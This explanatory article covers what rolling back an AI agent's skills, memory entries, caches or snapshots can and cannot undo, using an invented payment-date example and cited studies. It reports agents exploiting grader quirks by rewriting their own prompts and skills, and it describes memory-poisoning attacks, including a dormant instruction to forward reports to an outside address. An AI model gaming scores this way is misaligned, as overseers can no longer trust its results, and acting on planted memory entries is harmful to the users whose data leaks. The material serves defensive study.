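# What rolling back an AI agent's learned skill or memory can and cannot undo

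## What an agent learns, and what a rollback changes

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps. The model reads the text it is given, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it finishes. Many agents also write notes for later use. Some of these notes are facts about a customer or a project, and others are procedures for doing a certain kind of task. If a note turns out to be wrong, the operator (the person or team in charge of the agent) can roll it back by deleting it or restoring an earlier version. A rollback is usually quick because the note is an ordinary file or database record, but it does not undo what the agent has already done while using the note. The agent may have used it for days, and in that time sent messages, changed records, made decisions and written more notes.

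### Learning without retraining

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay the same while an agent works. The context changes from task to task. It is the text the model reads before it produces its next step, including its instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls. According to *Using agent memory*, a manual page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, every session starts by default with a fresh context, and whatever the agent built up in the last one is gone. The agent then has to work out the same routine again every time it needs it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) argues against retraining the model on each new routine, because the routines depend on software and company conventions that change faster than anyone retrains a model.

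Developers let the agent keep text outside the model and load it later. As the agent works, it leaves a record of commands, results and corrections. A language model, often the same one the agent uses, condenses this record into short pieces of text, which the system stores and loads into the context in later tasks. The added text changes how the model behaves.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, write this loop as a formula. Call the agent's collection of skills before round $r$ of task-solving $M_{r-1}$. The agent solves the round's tasks with $M_{r-1}$ in its context and then writes a set of new skills, $S_r$:

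$$M_r = M_{r-1} \cup G(S_r), \qquad S_r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid M_{r-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the distilling step and $G$ is a filter that decides which new skills to accept. In existing systems, according to the paper, $G$ accepts nearly everything except duplicates. The condition after the bar matters for rollback because the agent writes each new skill with the old ones in view, so a mistake in an old skill can end up in a new one that never mentions it. This is why removing only the original bad skills recovered just 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points of task success that the test agent had lost.

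Distilling turns a record into a rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into operations that systems combine in different ways: selecting the runs worth learning from, abstracting them into compact lessons, organising scattered lessons into a structured memory, and packaging the result as a workflow or code. Voyager, an early agent that played Minecraft, kept its successful runs and built executable skills from them.

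Hermes Agent is a current product that runs the loop. According to *Skills System*, a page in the manual from its maker, Nous Research, the agent saves a skill when it has worked out a multi-step procedure worth repeating, when it has found something that works after errors, or when the user has corrected it. A skill should hold "lessons, not logs", meaning a general rule with a clause on why it holds, and no dates, incident reports or quoted chat. This keeps skills short, but it also means that someone who opens a skill to trace a mistake will probably not find which task the rule came from. By default, Hermes writes skills without asking for approval, including in a background review after it has replied to the user. An operator who wants to approve each change first has to turn that setting on.

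Anthropic offers a batch version of the distilling step as a research preview. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job that takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The job leaves the old store unchanged, so the operator can inspect the new one and discard it. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, operators can either review changes or let them go in automatically. One customer in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* credits stored lessons with 97% fewer first-pass errors. A testimonial in a product announcement is weak evidence for the size of the benefit, but it shows why companies want agents that write to their own memory.

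### Skills and memory entries

A *skill* is a stored, reusable procedure that an agent loads when a task calls for it. It can consist of instructions, a script, or both. Badhe and colleagues exclude standing instructions that are included in every context, such as "always answer in this format", because the agent does not load them for a particular kind of task. They also exclude bare tools such as a web search, although a procedure for searching, checking the result and falling back on an archived copy would count as a skill. They add that nobody can fully verify a skill before use, whereas a program can check a tool's inputs against a fixed format.

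Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The format is now an open standard that Hermes also supports. At the start, the agent has only each skill's name and description in its context. It reads the full file when a task seems to need it, and it can run a script from the folder without reading the script. The model then sees only what the script returns, so a result produced by a mistake in the script looks like any other.

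An agent's *skill library* is the set of skills it can currently draw on. Libraries can grow fast. When Shang and colleagues tested an agent without a filter, its library grew from 35 skills to 179 in five rounds over the same 50 tasks.

A *memory entry* is a stored fact, summary or lesson that an agent can retrieve in later tasks. Hermes keeps its entries small and in context at all times. Anthropic's version is a directory of text files, up to 2,000 per store, which the agent opens with its usual file tools. Bad entries can come from attacks as well as mistakes. Anthropic warns that if an agent handles untrusted web pages or messages, an attacker's text could get it to write malicious content into the store, which later sessions would treat as trusted memory.

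*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recalled facts, which the model may weigh as evidence, from recalled skills, which are actions ready to run. In practice the distinction is less clear. In one of the paper's own examples, a stored preference silently fills in the settings of a tool call, so a one-line memory entry can do as much damage as a script.

### An invented example: the date skill

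In this invented example, a company uses an agent to track customer payments, and customers send notices saying when they will pay. On day 1, the agent writes a skill for reading the dates in these notices. The skill takes the month first, so it reads 03/04 as 4 March, but the customers write the day first and mean 3 April.

By day 10 the agent has processed 60 notices and read most of the dates correctly. If the day is above 12, as in 25/04, only one reading is possible, and the skill uses it. If the two numbers are equal, as in 05/05, their order makes no difference. The skill misreads every other date. A year has 12 × 12 = 144 dates with a day of 12 or below, and 12 of those have equal numbers, which leaves 132 of the 365 dates misread. If payment dates are spread evenly over the year, the agent misreads the date in about 22 of the 60 notices (60 × 132/365).

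The skill makes half of the 132 dates too early and half too late, because every pair of unequal numbers occurs in both orders. For example, it puts 03/04 thirty days early and 04/03 thirty days late. A date that is too early can make a customer look overdue, and by day 10 five customers have received reminders for payments that were not yet due. Dates that are too late produce no reminder, so nobody complains about them.

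Customer A, one of the five, had announced a payment for 03/04. When 4 March passed and no money arrived, the agent sent a reminder and stored the memory entry "customer A pays late". It then used that entry to write a second skill, for setting credit terms (how long a customer may take to pay), and followed that skill to shorten A's terms. Separately, on day 4, another team's agent copied the date skill into its own library and reworded it.

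On day 10 one of the five customers complains, and the operator traces the reminder to the date skill.

### Revert, restore, compensate, revoke

The operator now has several operations to choose from, which differ in what they touch. *Rollback* is the general word for the first two.

To *revert* is to restore one skill or memory entry to an earlier version, or to remove it. In Git, a program that tracks the history of code, the revert command similarly records a new change that reverses an earlier one, often a single faulty one. Anthropic's memory stores make reverting possible by saving a permanent version of an entry each time it changes. In the example, the operator reverts by removing the date skill and leaving the rest of the agent's library and memory unchanged.

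To *restore* an agent is to put back a whole saved copy of its state, called a *snapshot*. If the operator loads a snapshot from the evening before day 1, the date skill disappears, along with everything else the agent has learned in ten days, useful or not. Even a restore changes only the state inside the snapshot's *recovery boundary* and leaves everything outside it as it is.

*Compensation* is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The operator compensates by writing to the five customers to say the reminder was a mistake, so each customer then has both messages.

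*Revocation* marks an entry as no longer valid, whether or not anyone deletes it. Many memory systems mark the entry without deleting it, which *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls soft revocation. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the system labels the old one invalid but keeps it, so that an auditor can later look up what the store held on a given date. If the operator soft-revokes "customer A pays late", the sentence stays in the store, labeled invalid.

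Reverting, restoring and revoking all change the agent's own state, while compensation addresses what the agent has done outside it. Ding and colleagues draw a similar line between rolling back internal state and rolling back committed effects such as payments. They put half-finished workflows, which need compensation for the steps already taken, in a class between the two. Of the 435 works they coded, 27 (6%) had a rollback mechanism for at least one of the three classes, and they judge the ability to undo a committed effect to be rarer still. Their collection doesn't cover the whole field, so the 6% is a rough guide.

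### What the revert on day 10 changes

The operator decides to revert. The date skill has no earlier version to go back to, so reverting it means removing the file. That is one changed file. What the skill led to in the meantime is still where it was, and it falls into four groups, the remainders of the rollback:

- Outputs and actions, meaning what the agent produced or did while it was using the skill. The payment records contain about 22 wrong dates, and five customers have a reminder in their inbox.
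- Decisions that rest on those outputs. Customer A still has shorter credit terms.
- *Derived entries*, which are skills or memory entries that an agent wrote with the help of an earlier one. The entry "customer A pays late" came out of a misread date, and the credit skill came out of that entry. Both are still in the agent's store, and neither mentions the date format.
- Copies. The other team's agent has had its own version of the date skill since day 4, in different words, and the operator who removed the original may not know that it exists.

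## Whether a reverted skill or memory stops acting

A rollback should at least stop the bad entry from influencing the agent. In the example, the agent should stop reading 03/04 as 4 March after day 10, whatever happens to the reminders and the credit terms. Removing the file often achieves this, but in experiments from 2026, agents acted on memory entries marked as revoked, and models acted on text that the application had already cut from the conversation.

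### Deletion, replacement and soft revocation

An operator can delete the record, so later searches won't find it, or replace it with a corrected version, such as a date skill that reads the day first. Soft revocation marks the record but leaves it in the store, so it only helps if the software that fetches memories for the agent checks the mark.

An operator can't always tell from the documentation which of these a memory system does. Shen and colleagues tested five systems, and two didn't behave as documented. The paper that introduced mem0 describes deleting a contradicted memory, but in the tests mem0 kept it. According to its documentation, langmem updates or removes outdated memories, but it overwrote them in only some of the test scenarios. If a system adds the new version and leaves the old one in place, the agent can receive both, with nothing to indicate which is current.

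### Five memory systems and a revoked policy

In each test, Shen and colleagues loaded a memory system with a revoked company policy and the policy that replaced it. They then asked an agent a routine question about the subject, such as whether to approve a software deployment. The memory system fetched the records closest to the question, and the agent chose between a safe action and an unsafe one that the old policy allowed but the new policy forbade. Eight of the nine scenarios were policy changes like this, on matters such as sending personal data to vendors, deleting backups or waiving a second login check. In the ninth, the revoked record was a stored instruction to grant access. Each of nine models from six vendors ran every scenario ten times, for a total of 810 trials per system and setting.

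The researchers either wrote the revocation directly into the store, in the system's own format, or gave the system ordinary text about the policy change and left it to infer that the old policy no longer applied.

| System | Revocation written directly | Revocation stated only in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Marks the old policy and returns it anyway | Marks the old policy in 4 of 9 scenarios |
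| mem0 | Marks the old policy and withholds it by default | Marks it in none, and stores both policies |
| langmem | Deletes the old policy | Marks it in none, and stores both policies |
| cognee | Deletes the old policy | Marks it in none, and stores both policies |
| Zep | Has no command for this | Marks the old policy in 6 of 9 scenarios, but doesn't pass the mark on |

Revocation failed in three ways. With ordinary text, mem0, langmem and cognee never recorded the revocation. Zep recorded it in most scenarios but returned the old policy without the revocation mark, so developers have nothing to filter by. Graphiti gives developers the mark, but its default search ignores it.

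The researchers tested what agents do with a revoked record in the two setups where the record carried a verified mark and still came back. These were Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its default filter switched off, so the mem0 result does not describe the product as shipped. Both setups returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials on Graphiti and 341 of 810 on mem0, or 699 of 1,620 overall (43.1%).

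The old policies rank high because these systems search by similarity to the question, which favors absolute wording, and the old policies tended to use more of it ("must be blocked", against "are monitored" in a replacement). The agent then receives only the text of the two policies, without their dates or the revocation mark, so even a capable model has to guess which one is in force. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, both small, cheap models, and the larger models fell in between.

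The 43.1% rate doesn't generalize to all memory systems. When the revocation came in ordinary text and nothing filtered the results, agents took the unsafe action in about 45% of trials on Zep, but in only 10% on Graphiti and 5% on cognee, possibly because text announcing a policy change can show the agent which policy is current. The rate also varied widely by scenario. Agents sent out personal data in 94.4% of trials but never deleted the compliance logs. In the five scenarios where the agent's instructions explicitly forbade the unsafe action, the rate was 12.9%, compared with 81.0% in the other four. The gap doesn't measure how much the prohibition helped, because the two groups cover different actions.

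### Why a filter works better than a warning

The chance of an unsafe action is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = P(\text{returned}) \times P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{returned})$$

The first factor depends on the memory system and the second on the model. In the 2,430 directly written trials on cognee, langmem and mem0 with its filter on, the old policy did not come back and there were no unsafe actions. The equation therefore has no term for unsafe actions without the old policy.

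A filter that drops marked records before the agent reads anything sets the first factor to zero. With the filter on, agents took the unsafe action in 0 of 1,620 trials. On mem0 the filter is a single setting, and switching it off changed 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model from safe to unsafe, and none from unsafe to safe.

A prompt that told the model to disregard superseded facts targeted the second factor and left the rate at 37.2%. The model could not follow the instruction reliably because nothing in its context showed which fact was superseded. One model, Gemma-3-27B, did slightly worse with the instruction than without it. A check on the agent's chosen action lowered the rate to 18.1%, but the researchers gave this check the text of the revoked policies, which a real check would not have.

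In a smaller test with decoy tools, agents that received the revoked policy used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs, and the filter reduced this to 8. A guardrail that blocked dangerous shell commands did not change the number, because the revoked policy also permitted actions that the guardrail did not classify as dangerous.

The filter has to cover every agent's reads. Shen and colleagues had a second agent review the first one's decision, using its own query to the same store. Without the filter, the reviewer made the same unsafe choice in 294 of 360 cases, even though the first agent had stored nothing about its decision. When the filter covered every agent's reads, none took the unsafe action. A developer who filters only the first agent's reads therefore loses much of the benefit of the review.

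The filter also helps only with records that carry a mark. When an agent stores its own decision, it creates a new, valid record (a derived entry, covered in a later section). When the researchers wrote such decisions straight into the store, 71.6% of the next agents acted unsafely even with the filter on. The figure was 7.5% when they used Graphiti's normal input, which discarded most of the decisions.

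For stores without usable marks, the researchers built a guard that withholds the older of two returned records if they share enough words and contradict each other, for example by giving different amounts. On Zep this reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 of 810, partly because Zep splits one policy into several records and revokes only some of them. Across all the setups with ordinary text, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 records that were still current. When dates were missing, an early version used the order of the search results to decide which record was older. On one store it kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records and reports the conflict if it can't establish which is older.

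### Sessions and indexes that still hold the old version

Deleting a file does not change text that an agent has already read. Suppose one of the company's agents opens the date skill at 9 a.m. on day 10 and starts on a batch of notices. If the operator deletes the file at 10 a.m., the agent will probably keep following the instructions until the session ends, because they are still in its context. Memory entries that a product always keeps in context, as Hermes does, raise the same problem from the start of a session.

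In long sessions, the harness (the code around the model) moves older parts of the conversation out of the context when it fills up and leaves a summary behind. That summary can repeat the month-first rule without mentioning the skill. Some harnesses can also load the older parts back later. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore lists four places that a complete rollback has to clean besides the agent's working files: the current context, the saved session history, the persistent memory, and the cache on the server that runs the model. In the saved history, marking the abandoned parts is enough, as long as the harness never reloads marked parts.

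The persistent memory can itself hold several copies of an entry. A search index is often a separate copy, built when the agent wrote the entry. If the operator edits the file by hand and nobody rebuilds the index, a search may return the old text. Memory systems that summarize add further copies. One design in the MemPoison study, discussed below, stores a message as a raw record and as a short note, and also works it into a summary of the whole episode. Deleting only the raw record leaves the note and the summary in place.

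### State on the server that runs the model

The server's cache is the hardest of these places to inspect. To produce its next word, a model computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each word or part of a word in its context. Servers often keep these in a *KV cache* so that the model only has to process the new text at the next step. If the application removes a passage from the conversation but keeps using the same cache, the model still uses keys and values computed when the passage was there.

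Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, give a condition for a clean rollback at this level. Call the corrected transcript $L^*$, and let $\kappa(L^*)$ be the cache the model would compute by reading that transcript from the start. The cache after the rollback, $K'$, should be the same:

$$K' = \kappa(L^*)$$

An application that keeps the old session gets $K' = \text{advance}(K_b, \delta)$ instead, where $K_b$ is the cache that includes the removed passage and $\delta$ is the new text.

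One experiment tested whether a message deleted from an agent's transcript can still affect its decisions through the cache. The agent had instructions to send a confidential document only to the finance desk. It read a message naming a different recipient, and the application then removed that message from the transcript and asked the agent to send the document. One run used the old cache, and another used a cache rebuilt from the clean transcript. The new text was the same in both, so only the cache could explain a difference. The message was a retrieved document, a tool result or a user's remark, each written in three strengths of wording. Testing these nine versions on seven families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) gave 63 cases.

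With the old cache, the agent sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 of the 63 cases, although that recipient's name was not in the text it had just received. With the rebuilt cache, this never happened. In all 63 cases, the old cache led to the same outcome as leaving the message in the prompt. To rule out an effect of the cache's length, the researchers overwrote only the recipient's name with neutral text of equal length, and all 25 errors disappeared.

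Two of the seven models failed in all nine of their cases, and three, including the largest, never failed. All seven were fairly small, so the 25 failures in 63 cases are weak evidence about the strongest current models. Zhang and Yang tested an abandoned step in a conversation, not a reverted skill, but the same mechanism should apply because a skill that a session has read is in the cache like any other text.

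How often a removed passage keeps acting through a cache depends on the software. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, reuse cached work only for text in the new request, so a removed passage is no longer used. The risk is in applications that keep a session's cache themselves, a documented way to speed up conversations in Hugging Face's transformers library. Outsiders can't see what commercial model providers' caches do.

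A built-in rollback function may not help. Zhang and Yang repeated the test with LangGraph, a framework for building agents that can return a conversation to an earlier point. LangGraph restored the transcript correctly each time, but it does not manage the cache, and the agent still chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases. Telling the agent to ignore rejected content reduced the errors only to 14, again because nothing labeled the leftover content as rejected. Rebuilding the cache worked, as did cutting it back to the last valid point or loading a copy saved before the message. These repairs affect only one session, so the operator doesn't have to restart the server for everyone.

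### The evidence that deletion works

Results are much better when an entry is actually gone from the store and the agent starts afresh. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deleting harmful entries planted in agents' memories restored normal behavior. Its benchmark has 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a single record contains a plain falsehood, such as an attacker's address presented as the new address for a company's software. At the second, the falsehood is spread over several records that look harmless one by one. At the third, a record such as an instruction to copy every month-end report to an outside address stays inactive until a certain task comes up.

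The researchers took the cases in which the agent had given the harmful answer, deleted the planted entry from the store, and reran the search and the task, which allowed other records to move up into the search results. The agent then gave a clean answer in 96.4% of cases at the first level, 90.5% at the second and 93.1% at the third. Agents whose memory had never contained a planted entry gave the right answer 94.4% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differ, but deletion seems to have brought the agents close to how they would have performed without the planted entry.

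This is good evidence that a deleted entry stops influencing an agent whose weights haven't changed. It is also the easy case, because the researchers had planted the entries and knew exactly which records to delete. If the memory system had turned one message into several records, they deleted them all together. An operator starts from a complaint about a reminder and has to trace it back to the entry that caused it.

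Finding and removing only some of the records in a harmful set helps less than removing all of them. Gao and colleagues tested harmful entries spread over two records, scoring how closely the agent's answer matched the harmful one. Removing both records from the search results lowered the score by 0.478 on average. The drops from removing each record alone added up to 0.654, which is 0.176 more. Removing one record therefore lowered the score by about 0.33 on average, roughly two thirds of the full effect.

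The planted entries were also isolated, because the agent did not spend days working with them and writing new entries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows planted instructions through up to 60 working sessions. It distinguishes persistence, where a search returns the original entry, from propagation, where the content has spread into other entries. Deleting the original ends its persistence but leaves the content that has already spread. Entries that mix good and bad content are even harder to clean up, because deleting one also removes something the agent needs.

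### When a revert does stop the entry

For the entry itself, a revert works under these conditions:

- The operator has found every record that holds the entry, including notes, summaries and index copies that the memory system made from it.
- No search can return those records. Deletion is the safest way to ensure this. Soft revocation is enough if the system actually recorded the mark and every agent that reads the store uses a filter that respects it.
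- No running session still has the old text. The simplest course is to end every session that loaded the entry and start new ones from a clean transcript. If a provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest sending the whole prompt again without any saved server state, or changing its opening so that no cached text matches.

The operator can check the result by opening a new session, giving the agent a notice dated 03/04, and looking at both the answer and the records the search returned. The records matter because a model that sees both an old rule and a new one may happen to choose correctly, as the models in the policy tests did more than half the time. The date skill is a single file, so all of this probably takes a few minutes on day 10. Rolling back the file stops it from causing new misreadings, but the agent will keep using the entries derived from it.

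## Restoring an earlier state of the whole agent

Restoring a snapshot from the evening before day 1 removes the date skill, the memory "customer A pays late" and the credit skill together. The main advantage over reverting is that nobody has to find the derived entries first. Restoring only works if the snapshot covers both the skills and the memory, and if the agent was in good order when the snapshot was saved.

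### What a snapshot covers

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore agents and sorts them by recovery boundary, meaning how much each one restores. Some save only the framework's state, which includes the conversation, the agent's progress through its task and its intermediate results. Others save the files in the agent's workspace, such as a software project. The widest boundary includes a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk and memory.

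Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, can restore a session to an earlier state. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, a developer picks a request in a session, and the rewind undoes that request and all later ones. It doesn't restore state shared across the whole application or across a user's sessions, and it doesn't reverse changes that tools have made in other systems. A lesson meant to outlast a session has to be stored outside it, so a rewind will generally leave the lesson in place. Google advises against rewinding a session that is in use, because the rewind doesn't update everything in one step.

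Hermes can restore workspace files if the user has turned on snapshots. It copies the project before it edits a file or runs a command it recognizes as destructive. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* lists what the copies leave out, including files over 10 MB, the contents of Git repositories nested inside the project, and anything the agent does inside a container (an isolated environment for running programs). The /rollback command restores files that Hermes changed, keeps those the user has edited since, and usually removes the latest turn of the conversation. The separate /undo command rewinds only the conversation. If a user goes back five snapshots with /rollback, the files may return to their state from hours earlier while the conversation loses only one turn.

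Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring the files undoes edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools, but usually not changes that it made by running shell commands or edits by a subagent (a helper that the agent starts for part of a task). Claude Code deletes a session's file snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one, unless the user changes this setting.

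E2B, which runs virtual machines for agents in the cloud, takes snapshots of both disk and memory, so programs can continue from where they were. Taking a snapshot cuts active connections, and the software at the other end has to reconnect. The lighter option in E2B's *filesystem only snapshots* keeps the files but restarts the machine, which loses everything in memory.

### Snapshots of skills and memories

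An operator who wants to undo learning needs a snapshot of the skill library or the memory store, which products often handle separately from the workspace. Hermes has a maintenance job, described in Nous Research's *Curator*, that archives unused skills and can merge overlapping ones. Before a merge, Hermes saves a snapshot of the library, and by default keeps the latest two. But merging is off by default, and without it the job takes no snapshots, so the operator has to take them by hand.

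Hermes also logs every change to a skill along with the earlier contents, so the operator can undo one change without affecting other skills. For the date skill, the operator would undo its creation, which removes the file. This revert works even if nobody has taken a snapshot.

Google's Memory Bank, a service that stores memories for agents, keeps a history of each memory. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, the rollback command restores one memory at a time to an earlier version. To return the whole store to day 0, the operator would have to repeat the command for every memory that has changed since. Old versions expire after 365 days by default, but if a memory is deleted, its history lasts only another 48 hours. The service can delete memories on its own when new information seems to invalidate them. If it deleted the entry "customer A pays on time" on day 5 because of the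 supposedly late payment, the operator could no longer get the entry back from the service by day 10.

The cloud provider DigitalOcean can restore an earlier version of an agent's settings only if the parts that version used still exist, including its knowledge bases (collections of documents the agent can search) and its guardrails. The documented condition is only that these parts are available, so the rollback would presumably still be possible if a knowledge base's contents had changed.

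### A restored agent is a mixture

A restore usually combines pieces from different times. Wu and colleagues model an agent as a set of components $P_1, \dots, P_n$, such as the conversation, the workspace and the memory store. Each component changes at its own pace, and $s_i^{k_i}$ is the state of component $i$ after $k_i$ steps. A snapshot saves the components in some set $K$, which is its recovery boundary:

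$$C_K = (s_i^{k_i})_{P_i \in K}$$

If the operator restores this snapshot at time $t$, the result $R$ is

$$R = (C_K \oplus U,\; W_t)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins the saved states to $U$, the states of the components outside the boundary. Those components may have kept running or restarted from an earlier point. $W_t$ is the outside world at the time of the restore. The restore doesn't change it, even if $K$ includes every component of the agent.

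Suppose the company's snapshot covers the skill library but not the memory store. A restore on day 10 then produces a combination that never existed before. The agent has its skills from day 0 and its memories from day 10, including "customer A pays late", while A has already received a reminder and has shorter credit terms.

Wu and colleagues use the term *execution continuity* for what a restore should preserve. The agent's states, decisions and assumptions should fit together as they would in an uninterrupted run. They describe five ways this can fail, one of which is that the agent forgets an external effect and repeats it (covered in the next section). The other four are:

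- Missing state. The snapshot leaves out something the agent needs. For example, an agent checks a configuration file and notes that it is valid, but the file is in a temporary folder outside the snapshot. After a crash, the system rebuilds the folder from a template. The agent trusts its note and uses a file that nobody has checked.
- Inconsistent state. The snapshot has all the parts, but they come from different moments. An agent fixes a bug, runs the tests and notes that they passed, and the restore then combines that note with the file from before the fix. To be consistent, a snapshot that reflects an event must also reflect whatever caused that event in the other saved components.
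- Changed outside world. The saved state matched the world at the time but no longer does. An agent saves a list of current employees, and one of them leaves. The restore brings back the old list, and the agent sends the former employee an internal document.
- Different outcome on replay. The agent repeats a step after the restore and gets another result. A release check that runs a random sample of tests finds a defect the first time. After the restore it draws a different sample, misses the defect and approves the release.

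### How often restored states fail to fit

To measure these failures, Wu and colleagues used 347 tasks, 241 of them command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark and the rest mostly work with operating systems, databases and a simulated household. They ran every task on five systems, 1,735 runs in all. LangGraph and CrewAI save framework state, Hermes and the coding agent Cline save workspace files, and E2B saves the virtual machine. In each run, the researchers restored a randomly chosen snapshot with the system's own restore function and looked for mismatches. The table shows how many of each system's 347 runs had each failure.

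| System | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed outside world | Different outcome on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 |
| All 1,735 runs | 1,166 (67.2%) | 489 (28.2%) | 198 (11.4%) | 1,174 (67.7%) |

E2B's snapshots had no missing or inconsistent state because they copy the disk and memory at the same moment. Hermes and Cline also save files, which creates a new problem because the files and the conversation can go back by different amounts. CrewAI had no problems from changes in the outside world because it saved its snapshots at the start of a task, before the agent had relied on anything outside, but this meant the agent had to redo the whole task.

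These rates measure hazards, and actual damage would be rarer. The researchers counted any mismatch involving something that could affect the task's outcome, even if the agent would have noticed and recovered. A different outcome on replay can also be an improvement, which is often why people retry a task. Operators would also normally choose a snapshot with more care than by picking one at random. The detection seems reliable, since a manual check of every case put its precision at 98.7%.

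Some stored statements can become false after a restore because their wording depends on when they are read, and this problem is easy to reduce. The researchers found 1,357 such references in saved state, most often the word "now". If an agent stores "the invoice is now overdue", that may no longer be true after a restore. Storing "the invoice was unpaid on 5 March" avoids the problem because it stays true whenever the agent reads it.

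### What "known-good" depends on

Operators usually want to return to the latest known-good snapshot. "Known-good" means that the snapshot passed certain tests on a certain date, with a particular model, set of tools and combination of skills. If any of these has changed, those results may no longer show that the snapshot is good.

The tests may have missed the fault. Suppose the operator tried the date skill on five notices on day 1. The skill reads a random date correctly with probability 233/365, so it would get all five right with probability (233/365)⁵, or about 11%. If the test only checks that the output is a valid date, the skill passes every time.

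Tests can also reward the wrong thing. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined large benchmark gains that agents had made by rewriting their own prompts, skills and memories. Across 27 pairings of a model and a benchmark, adding a single sentence to the original agent recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After the researchers repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8.

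Even fair tests cover only some of an agent's tasks. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write a harness for playing puzzle games and revise it twice. The revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five games the models had learned from, but by only 2.80 points on twenty others. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a PDF-handling skill that had evolved in one professional role lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points in another.

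The date matters because the work changes over time. Coding agents in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tuned their solutions on one year's data, and the gains shrank by two thirds on a later year's data. A skill for filling in a supplier's web form can likewise pass every test in March and fail in April if the supplier redesigns the form.

A skill's test results also depend on the model using it. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Skill Transfer* that a skill that greatly helps a strong model can make a weak one perform worse than it would with no skill. They suspect that the strong model fills in steps the skill leaves out. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) paired models that wrote skills with models that used them, and in 25% of the pairings the skills made performance worse. So if the company has switched to a cheaper model since day 0, the old test results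 are a poor guide to how the restored skills will perform. The harness matters too, since the ranking of coding agents in *Identical Runs, Different Results* reversed between models.

Skills also affect each other. In *One Skill Too Many* (2026), installing a second skill reduced the share of runs that used the first by 19.9 percentage points. In *SkillFusion* (2026), the success rate on programming tasks was 0.823 with a single skill and 0.631 with a set of skills whose instructions contradicted, repeated and competed with each other. The researchers created these conflicts on purpose, so an ordinary pair of skills would probably do less harm.

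Restoring a snapshot can bring back a set of skills that passed its tests together, while removing one skill creates a set that nobody has tested. This favors restoring over reverting only if someone tested the whole library and the agent used the skills in it during the tests. The framework in *VisualEvolve* (2026) scores each snapshot of a skill library on a fixed set of examples and records which skills the agent loaded for each example. The operator can use such a record to see which skills a good score covers.

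### Snapshots that already contain the fault

People often notice a fault long after it enters the agent. If the company saves a snapshot every evening, all nine snapshots from day 1 to day 9 contain the faulty date skill, so restoring the latest one before the complaint would not remove it.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the causes of 95 failed agent runs. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible 67% of the run later. In 37 of the 88, the fault entered before the step that human annotators had marked as the decisive mistake. Restoring the agent to just before the marked step in those runs would have left the fault in place.

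Restoring an early enough state may not help either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the problem was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. These numbers are only a rough guide, because nobody reran the agents to check and the runs were single tasks rather than libraries built up over weeks.

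Some systems take this into account when choosing a snapshot. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) has a language model select the restore point and instructs it to prefer a state without the obstacle that blocked the agent. If the agent's only problem is a mistaken belief that contradicts evidence in its notes, the method treats a restore as the wrong remedy.

Supercomputing has a similar problem. A hardware error can silently corrupt data, and the program may save several snapshots before anyone notices. According to *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017), keeping two snapshots is sufficient if the delay before detection is no longer than the interval between snapshots. The same reasoning works for longer delays. If a fault goes unnoticed for a time $L$ and the system saves a snapshot every $T$, up to $\lceil L/T \rceil$ snapshots can contain the fault ($\lceil\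 \rceil$ means rounding up). To be sure of having a clean one, the operator needs to keep

$$\lceil L/T \rceil + 1$$

snapshots. The date skill went unnoticed for nine days, so with nightly snapshots the company needs ten. Hermes keeps two snapshots of the skill library, and with merging turned on it takes them about a week apart. If it took them on days 2 and 9, both contain the date skill.

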